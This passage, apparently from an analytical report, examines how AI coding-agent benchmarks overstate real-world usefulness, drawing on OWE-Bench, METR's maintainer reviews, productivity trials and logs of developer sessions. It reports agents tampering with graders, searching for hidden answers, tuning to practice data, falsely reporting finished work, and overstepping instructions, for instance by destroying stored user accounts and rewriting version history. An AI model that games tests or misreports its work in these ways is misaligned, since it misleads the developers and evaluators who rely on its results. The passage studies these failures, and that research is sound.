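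Agents can also tune to a score themselves, within a single run. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. On most tasks, agents could test their work on example cases before the graders froze it and scored it on hidden cases. On the 21 tasks where the graders could apply the same scoring rule to both sets, the agents' work scored 18 points higher on the example cases than on the hidden ones.

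Cole and colleagues call this difference the "deployment gap", although both scores come from a benchmark of artificial tasks. They caution that a raw gap is not evidence of overfitting, which means fitting a solution so closely to known cases that it works less well on others. The hidden cases may simply be harder, or the provided ones may include their answers. Some tasks deliberately use different kinds of data for the provided and hidden cases. In one, agents learn to recognise faults in machine bearings and are graded on machines they have never seen. Every solution got a perfect score on the provided data, and the gap was 67 points. Without this task and a similar one about satellite images, the average gap is 12 points.

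One way to separate difficulty from tuning is to score a fixed reference design on both sets. If A is the agents' score and R the reference's, the excess drop is

(A on provided cases − A on hidden cases) − (R on provided cases − R on hidden cases).

Suppose an agent's score falls from 0.60 on the public set to 0.45 on the hidden set, while the reference's score falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The reference hasn't changed between the two sets, so its drop of 0.10 suggests that the hidden cases are harder. The agent's drop of 0.15 is 0.05 larger than the reference's.

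Cole and colleagues report this comparison for a task in which agents improve a procedure for finding the cheapest concrete building frame that passes the structural checks. The reference is the set of best known designs. For six models, the agents' drop exceeded the reference's by 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.019 to 0.187. About half of this excess is related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden set. An agent whose method works poorly for large buildings would lose points there even if it had never tuned to the examples. The other half, about 0.05, is smaller than the whole estimate's margin of error. The comparison therefore gives weak evidence of overfitting on this task and no estimate for the other 25.

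Case studies of failed attempts provide more direct evidence. Asked to make MicroPython, a small version of the Python language, faster, GPT-6.1 Sol added shortcuts for individual practice programs but did little to speed up the interpreter that runs them all. Gemini 4 Argon sped up a database with shortcuts that relied on quirks of the practice data, much like the key-value store that kept only seeds. Of 896 attempts at software tasks, 134 passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden ones.

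In another experiment, Cole and colleagues took finished solutions to two tasks and had a new run of the same model work on each for one more hour. In 92 of the 384 runs, the hidden score ended up lower. The score on the provided cases held steady or rose in 80 of those 92, so an agent watching that score would have had no reason to stop. Cole and colleagues told half of the agents to validate each change before accepting it. Those agents kept the original solution more often, but their hidden scores were no better on average, probably because they were still checking against the same limited cases.

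### Scoring runs in which the agent cheats

Some agents raise their score without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the grader or searching for hidden answers. Cole and colleagues checked all 2,912 runs and found such attempts in 38, or 1.3%. Eight of the attempts earned points, which the team set to zero. This correction lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points and changed no ranks.

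In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at between 11.3 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how cheating is scored. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need for it, at which an agent succeeds half the time.

The range is so wide partly because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve to the agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If an agent solves most of even the longest tasks, that length is greater than any task in the test, and reclassifying a few runs can change it a lot. On a benchmark that reports a simple average, each reclassified run changes the score by the same small amount.

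When an agent cheats on a task, closing the loophole and running the task again measures its ability better than scoring the run as a success or a failure. Scoring it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do, and scoring it as a failure assumes the agent couldn't have solved the task honestly. That assumption can be wrong, as it was for most of the solutions copied from GitHub on SWE-bench Pro. The cheating also matters to a company that wants to use the agent, because an agent that games a test may also find ways around the company's own checks.

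### What a ranking still predicts

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that practice on a test builds real skill, and that scores can rank models correctly even if they are all too high. OWE-Bench supports both points. When Cole and colleagues picked the best of eight attempts by its score on the provided cases, its hidden score averaged 32.2, compared with 25.8 for a random attempt. Picking the attempt with the highest hidden score would have given 38.0, so choosing by the visible score captured about half of the possible gain. The advantage also held on 16 new buildings made for a follow-up test. In the example with ten equal versions, the same selection procedure raised the score without any real improvement, but here the attempts differed in quality and the visible score reflected some of that difference.

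Choosing by visible score helps least where that score is most misleading. Across the 21 tasks, the benefit tended to be smaller where the gap was larger (a rank correlation of −0.81). On the bearing task, where every attempt looked perfect, the benefit was zero.

The provided and hidden cases ranked the models in almost the same order. The rank correlation between average scores on the two sets was 0.96, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 0.99. Thirteen of the 14 models scored 10 to 22 points higher on the provided cases, so their scores were inflated by broadly similar amounts. Argon scored 35 points higher, and the provided cases would have placed it fifth instead of eighth. Cole and colleagues speculate that training that rewards passing visible tests could produce such a pattern, but they haven't tested this.

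The contrast with the competition's −0.13 is smaller than it looks. OWE-Bench compares models whose overall scores range from 1% to 55%, and it averages eight attempts at each task. Differences that large still show despite a lot of noise and some uneven tuning. The competition compared variants of one model on 11 tasks. Even on OWE-Bench, the second- to fourth-ranked models score within a point of each other on the hidden cases, and their order changes between the two sets. A leaderboard can therefore be good at separating strong models from weak ones but nearly useless for choosing between models with similar scores.

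Rankings also carry over less well when the new tasks are of a different kind. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues cite an analysis of six dissimilar agent benchmarks in which rank correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. They also cite a benchmark for predicting equipment faults, where success fell from 84.1% on bearings to 42.7% on motors, though the tasks had the same form. Rewriting requests in the looser style of a machine operator lowered success from 80.6% to 48.6%. Both of these drops are in success rates, and the agents' ranking could stay the same if all of them were affected alike.

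Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues want leaderboards to report predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between agents' ranks on the benchmark and their ranks on tasks outside it. They propose three tests of increasing severity: holding back a random part of the benchmark, ranking agents on some types of equipment and testing them on another, and rewording the tasks without changing their meaning. If the correlation stays at 0.85 or above on at least two of the three, they would consider their worry about leaderboards unfounded.

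As the competition illustrates, noise alone can push the correlation far below the 0.85 threshold when there are few tasks and the agents are similar, so a low value doesn't show that anybody has tuned to the benchmark. Organisers would first need to know how closely the rankings agree when they repeat the test on equivalent tasks. The authors also acknowledge that they have no data linking rankings to results in real operations, such as how often people overrule the agent. OWE-Bench doesn't provide such data either, since both measure how well one test predicts another.

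Microsoft advises comparing models on five to ten of a company's own tasks, with its own harness. This deals with specialisation, since the tasks have the form the company cares about, but the sample is again small. Two equally good models can easily differ by 20 points on ten pass-or-fail tasks. Repeating each task several times reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, but not in the choice of tasks.

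## Patches that pass the tests but would not be merged

Hidden tests are harder to game than public ones, but software still decides whether a patch passes. In an open-source project, a patch also needs approval from a maintainer, one of the people who look after the code and decide which changes to merge into the official version. In March 2026, METR published a study in which maintainers reviewed patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

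### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. The four maintainers reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks were small, with the developers' own fixes changing about 17 lines on average.

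The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in a private copy of the project's old code. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason when they rejected one. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written the patch, though they may sometimes have been able to tell from the style.

Reviewers aren't perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 gold patches, which the projects had merged at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, although they rated about 85% of them as at least four fifths of the way to an acceptable patch. METR therefore treats 68% as full marks and divides each model's acceptance rate by it:

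adjusted rate = share accepted / 0.68.

If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. The benchmark score needs no such adjustment because every gold patch passes the benchmark's tests.

On average, the benchmark score was 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' raw acceptance rate, and 24.2 points higher than the rate adjusted for their strictness with human work. Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and about 23% also satisfied the maintainers, or 33% after the adjustment. The maintainers therefore rejected about six in ten of the patches that had passed, or about four in ten after the adjustment.

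The adjustment assumes that maintainers are equally strict with both kinds of patch. If they recognised some gold patches as code already in their project, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too wide. The 68% also comes from only 47 patches, with a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 80%. Over that range, the adjusted gap would vary from 16 to 29 points. METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

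### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers chose from three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its code was poor, for example long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions. An agent may be able to fix poor code after one comment from the reviewer. A patch that passes the tests without fixing the issue is worse, because a user who trusted the tests would ship the bug. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* (2026) quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to such functional errors.

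The mix of faults changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted, but many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality.

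The automatic grader passed 61 of GPT-5's patches and 63 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's on these tasks, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code substantially worse. A team choosing between the two by benchmark score would have missed a difference that its reviewers would regularly notice.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant maintainer approval. GPT-5's fell from 39 minutes to 2. These ratios are much larger than the ratio between the acceptance rates because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and success falls only slowly as they get longer. A small drop in success rates therefore greatly reduces the task length at which success crosses 50%. METR doesn't mention adjusting these figures for the 68% baseline, so they probably reflect some strictness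 that maintainers would also have applied to human patches.

### Whether the gap is growing

Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. If that continued, benchmarks would increasingly overstate progress. But the standard error is 5.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to +20 points a year, which includes zero.

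The result also depends heavily on GPT-5. When METR kept only models that were the best on the benchmark at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn's tasks, the acceptance rate rose faster than the benchmark score.

Without the adjustment, the difference in yearly progress is 15.5 points with a standard error of 4.6, which looks more solid. But part of that difference would appear even if maintainers always rejected a third of good patches, because the raw gap would widen as agents produced more of them. METR calls its evidence on the trend weak, and five models are probably too few to provide stronger evidence.

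### First drafts without feedback

The agents had one attempt at each task and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch and submit it again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches, and expects that better prompts could remove many of the code quality faults. The study measures how often an agent's first draft is good enough to merge, which matters most to someone who wants to hand over a task and not look at it again.

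The maintainers also reviewed the patches without the automated checks that usually run on every proposed change. METR told them that the patches had passed tests, but normally software would also have flagged many style faults before a maintainer looked, and an agent could have corrected them. On the other hand, METR favoured the agents by deleting stray debugging files from the patches and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a real project might have required.

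The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so pytest's larger gap may be due to higher project standards or a stricter reviewer.

The models are the most dated part of the study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already behind the best agents when the results appeared. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, expects even two- to tenfold gaps in performance to close quickly, because AI capabilities double every three to six months. That is reasonable for functional errors, but code quality may not improve as fast. GPT-5 was newer than Claude Opus 4 and passed about as many tests, yet its code was worse.

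### One in 27 and 59.4%

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 tasks, and they found a valid patch for only one task (3.7%). This seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding of serious defects in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, many of them tests that reject correct fixes.

Much of the difference comes from how the two samples were chosen. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 struggled with, which are especially likely to have tests that reject correct fixes. METR's 31 patches, which came from a pilot and a later check, weren't a random sample either, but METR didn't select them for repeated failure.

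Another difference is that OpenAI asked whether something was wrong with the task, while METR asked whether a particular patch deserved to be merged. A patch can fail an unfair test and still be wrong for other reasons. This is especially likely with a weak agent such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which failed about two thirds of METR's tasks, probably mostly because its patches didn't work.

METR's 3.7% comes from only 27 tasks, and its 95% interval reaches up to about 19%. That is above OpenAI's minimum of 16.4% for the whole benchmark, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other. METR found that correcting for a rate of 3.7% changes little, but if 19% of the failing patches were good enough to merge, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12. Even then, the benchmark score would overstate how many patches maintainers accept.

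### Experienced developers who were slower with AI

People who use AI at work can correct a bad first draft, so a low acceptance rate doesn't show whether AI saves them time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial for METR that tested whether AI saves developers time. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years.

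The developers listed bugs and features they wanted to work on and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The equivalent of a coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. If they could, most of them used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running on Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they were free to use other tools or none. They recorded how long they spent on each task, including any changes that a reviewer asked for afterwards. Becker and colleagues defined the effect of AI as

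S = (expected time with AI allowed / expected time with AI disallowed) − 1,

so a negative value means that AI saves time.

The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

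The best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified without help. METR notes that the maintainers' verdicts make the slowdown slightly less surprising, since a draft that passes the tests may still need a lot of work. The verdicts don't fully explain the slowdown. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible influences and found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten.

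The trial's setting was difficult for AI to help in. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had high standards for contributions, and the developers already knew the code well. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before. The trial is also weaker evidence about agents than its tools suggest. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant is unsure whether they used agents at all in the beginning, and describes the models released later in the trial as far more capable.

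### The follow-up that lost its control group

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%), and the new developers 4% less (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect.

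METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants held back certain tasks because a coin flip might have required them to do the work without AI. One developer avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Such tasks would have shown the largest time savings. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made working without AI even less attractive.

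Some participants started tasks without AI and never finished them. Others ran an agent in the background while working on something else, so they found it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken. METR concludes that AI probably saved more time than estimated, but that the data are only very weak evidence of how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent analysis, estimates savings of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those where the developers had expected AI to help substantially. This supports METR's worry about the missing tasks, although no analysis of the submitted tasks can show how the missing ones would have gone.

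METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. In one, a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI (METR, 2026). By these estimates, the work went 1.5 to 13 times as fast, depending on the person. METR calls this a soft upper bound on the real benefit. One reason for caution is that people use agents for tasks they would never have bothered to do by hand.

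For the same reason, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately how much longer their tasks would take without AI (speed) and how much more useful work they produced because of it (value). A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour may save days of work on it, but the dashboard may add little to the project. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording.

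These answers are hard to check. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded. The respondents put their gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3x, although METR's own trial measured a slowdown around that time. The two groups differ, and value isn't the same as speed, but the trial's participants also believed in a gain that the measurements didn't show. METR's staff, who know that result well, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and judged both claims exaggerated.

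### More code, and somewhat more software

Counting what developers publish avoids the problem of self-reports. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with usage records from Microsoft. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Many developers from the same year may have been using AI without leaving a public trace, which would have made them a poor comparison.

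The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; supervised agents, which work alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which take a task and return a finished proposal. The table shows how much each outcome had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Weekly outcome | What it counts | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
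|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Lines changed | 228.2% | 741.3% | 658.3% | 1,627.8% |
| Commits | Saved sets of changes | 35.9% | 109.1% | 33.6% | 178.6% |
| Pull requests | Changes submitted for review | 11.0% | 65.5% | 71.8% | 148.3% |
| Repositories | Projects the developer worked on | 13.6% | 25.5% | 13.8% | 52.9% |
| Releases | Published versions of a project | 10.2% | 20.3% | not measured | 30.5% |

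The widely reported finding that coding activity rose by up to 180% while releases rose by 30% comes from the last column. That column adds up effects on different people, since the autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. The percentages are also averages of each developer's change, so going from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% increase. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

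The release figures cover only 2,800 of about 17,000 Claude Code users, because Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage change only for developers who had published something in the weeks before adoption. If these were mostly very active developers, who generally gain less from AI, the figures would overstate the contrast between commits and releases. However, the same decline from code to releases appears across the range of earlier activity.

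Developers may also adopt a new tool just when they are about to do a lot of work. To see how much this matters, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who had started using Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Their commits were still up by 23% after the initial excitement had passed, far less than the 109% increase with supervised agents.

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which people's work at each stage limits how much of the extra code gets through. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A while human effort at the next stage stays the same. Output at the next stage then grows by the factor

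G = (θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly a stage's output depends on the work coming in, and σ measures how easily more incoming work can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts that it would multiply the number of files changed by 1.55. The observed factor was 1.51. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%, because somebody still has to turn the code into working files.

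Supervised agents increased the number of files by 187%, well beyond that limit. This fits the idea that agents also do some of the work at later stages, and suggests that the bottleneck can move as agents improve. Demirer and colleagues, who regard the model as highly simplified, use the same two values at every stage. They chose those values to match the autocomplete data, so the close fit to that data is not independent confirmation of the model.

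The study also doesn't identify review as the bottleneck. The pull-request figure counts changes that developers submitted, whether or not a maintainer merged them. Frequent rejections like those in METR's study could explain part of the decline, but so could time spent on testing or on deciding what to build. The number of releases is also an imperfect measure, because a project that publishes a new version every month can put twice as much into each one without changing the count. The data also leave out software that companies use only internally.

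App store ratings provide a rough check on whether people use the extra software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before 2025 to around 100,000 in April 2026. Each month's new apps still received about the same total number of ratings in their first three months, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are worse or people just haven't found them.

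## What goes wrong in 20,574 real coding sessions

Merged patches and published releases show only how the work turned out, so researchers have started to study logs of conversations between developers and their agents to see what goes wrong along the way. A 2026 study searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories for episodes in which a developer told the agent it had got something wrong. The most common complaint, in 38.33% of episodes, was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction. Faulty code, the main thing coding benchmarks test for, came fourth at 17.82%.

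### From 29,896 candidate episodes to 16,118

Developers published these logs using one of two recording tools, SpecStory or Entire.io. The Entire.io logs belong to a growing public collection described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). In some sessions the developer used an agent built into a code editor, and in others a command-line agent, which developers tend to give larger pieces of work.

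An episode counted only if the developer visibly objected, for example by correcting the agent, repeating an instruction or reporting that a feature still didn't work. This rule makes the developers the judges of what went wrong, but it leaves out every failure they tolerated without comment, such as an agent reorganising a file that nobody had asked it to touch.

GPT-5.4 read the sessions and extracted 29,896 candidate episodes, each with quotations as evidence. It then checked whether the quotations supported each episode and kept 16,118 of them, or 54%. In about 39% of the discarded episodes, it had flagged the agent for something the developer hadn't objected to. In another 36%, it had reported that the agent never carried out an action, which couldn't be verified because the logs don't always include the agent's edits and commands. The strict check seems justified, because when the researchers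 relaxed it as an experiment and read 30 of the extra episodes, 27 were false alarms.

Human experts agreed with 93% of the episodes they reviewed and with 82% of the labels. On a sample of 500 sessions, Claude Opus 4.8 found 362 episodes, compared with GPT-5.4's 340, with a similar mix of types. The broad proportions are therefore probably right, but the experts disagreed with nearly one label in five, so a difference of a few percentage points between two types may come from labelling errors.

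### Seven kinds of failure

| Kind of failure | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broken instruction | 38.33% | While setting up login without passwords, an agent destroyed an app's stored user accounts. After the developer protested, it prepared changes that would have deleted them again. |
| Misread intent | 26.95% | A developer asked for pagination. The agent built a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, and the developer couldn't find the next page. |
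| False report of its own work | 22.58% | An agent confirmed that all ten parts of a task were complete. The developer then got an error because the database lacked a column. |
| Faulty code | 17.82% | An agent added a test that expected the year 1961 where the existing program returns 1936. |
| Wrong diagnosis | 11.56% | An agent blamed build errors on outdated settings and claimed that the files named in the errors didn't exist. The next build gave the same errors. |
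| Overreach | 10.20% | A developer asked why a slide was in landscape format. The agent changed the format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. |
| Malformed command | 2.87% | An agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's version of PowerShell doesn't accept. |

The shares add up to about 131% because 30% of the episodes have more than one label. For instance, over a quarter of the false reports also involved a broken instruction, with the agent claiming to have met a condition it hadn't.

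The boundaries between the categories are not sharp. The researchers define a broken instruction as one that the developer stated literally, but in the example they chose as representative, the agent should have inferred that it must not delete the user accounts. The "broken instruction" label fits the second attempt better than the first, because by then the developer had complained about the lost data.

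The researchers attributed only 15.36% of the episodes to an underspecified request, one that left out something the agent needed to know. That share is surprisingly low given how little detail *RealSWE* found in real requests. In 36.49% of episodes, the agent had failed to follow a clear instruction for no visible reason, and in 26.85% they couldn't determine the cause from the log. These results suggest that longer instructions would prevent only some of the complaints, since agents also ignore what developers do write down.

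These percentages cover only the mistakes developers complained about, not everything agents got wrong. Developers are quick to object when an agent ignores something they have just told it, but they may fix a small coding error themselves without mentioning it. The researchers therefore expect their data to cover broken instructions and overreach better than faulty code, so faulty code may account for more than 17.82% of the agents' mistakes. Experiments that vary how much a request leaves out can measure the effect of vagueness more directly.

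### What the failures cost and who repairs them

In 90.50% of the 16,118 episodes, the developer lost time or trust but the system wasn't damaged. Another 8.44% involved easily reversible damage, usually to the code itself. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted work that the developer hadn't yet saved to it. In five of the 11, the damage affected systems outside the project, compared with about 3% of the episodes with easily reversible damage.

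The rate of lasting damage was low partly because developers often stepped in before a mistake spread, as in the second attempt on the user accounts. Agents that work for hours in the background have nobody to do this. Among the episodes with damage, 7.82% of those on the command line affected outside systems, compared with 1.60% of those in code editors. The tasks and agents in the two settings also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of supervision.

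A repair is visible in the logs for only 1,504 episodes (9.33%), because developers tend to report that something is broken and then move on without comment once it works. In 91.49% of these episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer's correction. In 5.52% the developer took over, and in 2.99% the agent corrected itself.

The 3% figure excludes errors that agents caught before the developer objected, so it isn't the share of their own errors that agents notice. It does show that once a developer has complained, the repair usually depends on that complaint. Malformed commands are a partial exception. Agents corrected about 20% of the resolved cases themselves, probably because the computer returns an error message immediately.

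### Fewer complaints, but a larger share about instructions

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per 100 developer messages fell by about 0.8 each month. Better agents are a likely reason, but the sample also shifted in the later months toward command-line sessions, which had about 5 episodes per 100 messages, compared with about 13 for sessions in code editors. That shift would have produced some of the decline even if neither kind of session had improved.

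Broken instructions and false reports also made up a growing share of the episodes, while the share involving wrong diagnoses, overreach and faulty code shrank. Because the total was falling, agents didn't necessarily break instructions more often than before.

The increase in the share of broken instructions holds up both on the command line and in editors. The evidence for an increase in false reports is weaker. Their share rose in both settings, but neither rise is statistically significant on its own. False reports are also more common on the command line (26.66% of episodes) than in editors (20.36%), so the shift towards command-line sessions could explain much of the overall increase.

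The researchers suspect that training rewards agents for code that passes tests and for appearing to finish the job, while nobody has an equally simple way to reward honest reports or respect for a developer's rules. That would be a form of tuning to a score. The explanation fits the trends, but the researchers can't test it because the session logs don't show how the models were trained.

### The same failures in benchmark runs

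The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a University of California, Berkeley catalogue of 14 ways that groups of cooperating agents fail, provides a comparison with benchmarks. Its dataset has 1,642 traces, which are step-by-step records of what the agents did. Three people independently labelled 15 traces, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

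MAST defines a failure as a run that doesn't achieve the task's objectives, while the session study counts a developer's objection as a failure. Their percentages therefore aren't comparable, though the kinds of failure they report are.

| Failure in real sessions | Closest entries in MAST | Can it show up without a user? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken instruction | Disobeying the task specification | Yes, if the grader checks that instruction |
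| Misread intent | Failing to ask for clarification | Only the missing question, not the wrong guess |
| False report of its own work | Incorrect verification, premature termination | Yes, but nobody acts on the report |
| Faulty code | No separate entry | Yes, as a failed test |
| Wrong diagnosis | No separate entry | Yes, if it leads to a failed test or someone reads the trace |
| Overreach | Task derailment | Only if the task defines what is off limits |
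| Malformed command | No separate entry | Yes, as an error message |

Agents break instructions both on benchmarks and in deployment. A benchmark task usually includes all its instructions at the start, while developers add theirs as they go. The longest 5% of command-line sessions contain 59 or more messages from the developer. An agent that follows every instruction in a one-page task may still forget by message 40 what the developer ruled out in message 3. But the session study attributes only 4.30% of its episodes to lost context, so long conversations don't seem to be the main reason.

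Misread intent is the clearest example of a failure that can only happen when there is a user. In the pagination example, page buttons and endless scrolling would both satisfy the request as worded. If a benchmark's tests accepted only page buttons, the instructions would have to mention them to be fair, as SWE-bench Pro V2 does with such requirements, and the agent would no longer have to guess which one was wanted. Some benchmark builders now try to restore that uncertainty by turning real sessions into tasks with a simulated user.

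An agent can also overreach without penalty when the tests cover only the requested fix. A grader could compare the changed files with a list of permitted ones, but the developer in the slide example would have objected to any change, because they had only asked a question.

The difference is subtler for false reports. Traces contain many wrong claims by agents about their own work. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to newer models doing investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Part of the gap between failed and successful runs follows from the definition, since an agent that approves its final answer in a failed run has approved a wrong answer. The 50% is more informative, because a benchmark score wouldn't reveal that half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful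 runs also contained a faulty check.

A grader that runs tests on the code also ignores the agent's closing message. If the code fails, an agent that admits it couldn't run the program gets the same zero as one that claims everything works. The difference matters to developers, because after the admission they know to test the program before releasing it.

Some failures listed in MAST, such as agents withholding information from each other or ignoring each other's input, don't appear among the developers' complaints. They may still occur in deployment. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent delegated at least one task to a subagent in 48% of Claude Code sessions. If a subagent fails to pass on a warning, the developer sees only the result and complains about faulty code.

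### How much of the agents' code developers keep

Baumann and colleagues measure failure differently, by following the agents' code into the finished project. The September 2026 version of SWE-chat contains almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories. Its sessions overlap with those in the 20,574-session study, so the two aren't fully independent evidence.

To trace the code, Baumann and colleagues replayed every edit the agent made and compared the result with the developer's final commit. They calculated two rates:

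coding efficiency = agent's lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote

survival rate = agent's lines in the commit / agent's lines left after its own rewrites

Coding efficiency was 59.4% and the survival rate was 65.4%. Most of the loss came from developers deleting 29.8% of the code the agents wrote. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 of these deletions by hand to see whether the code had only been moved or restructured. In 92 cases, it was gone entirely.

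The first version of the paper, from April 2026, reported an efficiency of 44.3%. The increase doesn't show that agents improved that much in five months, because the number of repositories also more than tripled and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Both efficiency figures leave out about half of the sessions because the researchers couldn't unambiguously match the agent's lines to a commit.

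Developers may delete a line that wasn't a mistake, because it was part of a temporary test or an idea they wanted to see before deciding against it. People also throw away much of the code they write themselves, and the paper gives no figure for how much. Without a human baseline like the one in METR's maintainer study, the 59.4% describes how developers use agents but not how far agents fall short of people.

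Agent code can also survive because developers don't check it closely. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, often called vibe coding, 65.0% of its lines survived, compared with 55.9% when developers and agents wrote the code together. Less scrutiny may explain the difference, but the agents may also have done better work in the vibe coding sessions.

### Pushback in half of all turns

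In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back in 50.2% of turns (4.5% interruptions and 45.7% pushback after the agent had finished). The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

The 45.7% is roughly nine times the session study's command-line rate of about 5 episodes per 100 messages. Much of this gap comes from different definitions. Baumann and colleagues classify every message separately and count it as pushback even when users simply change their minds, such as deciding to skip the tests after all. The session study counts problems that held the developer up, treats repeated complaints about the same problem as one episode, and discards almost half of its candidate episodes.

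The classification is also rough. Baumann and colleagues used a small, cheap language model because it had to read the whole preceding conversation for each message. On 100 human-labeled messages, it correctly separated pushback from other messages 79% of the time. If all its errors went in the same direction, the true share of pushback could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%.

Sessions can go well even when users push back often. Another model rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. Many users correct the agent in small steps until they are satisfied. Interruptions can also be a normal part of the work. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent had just finished a plan and was about to carry it out, which is a sensible moment to stop it.

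The rate also varies with the type of work. Messages about an application's visible parts, such as layout and buttons, drew pushback 74% of the time, probably because users often know what looks right only when they see it. Many requests don't resemble benchmark tasks. The most common specific purpose was understanding existing code (18.2% of messages), compared with 12.1% each for writing new code and fixing bugs.

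### Failures without a complaint

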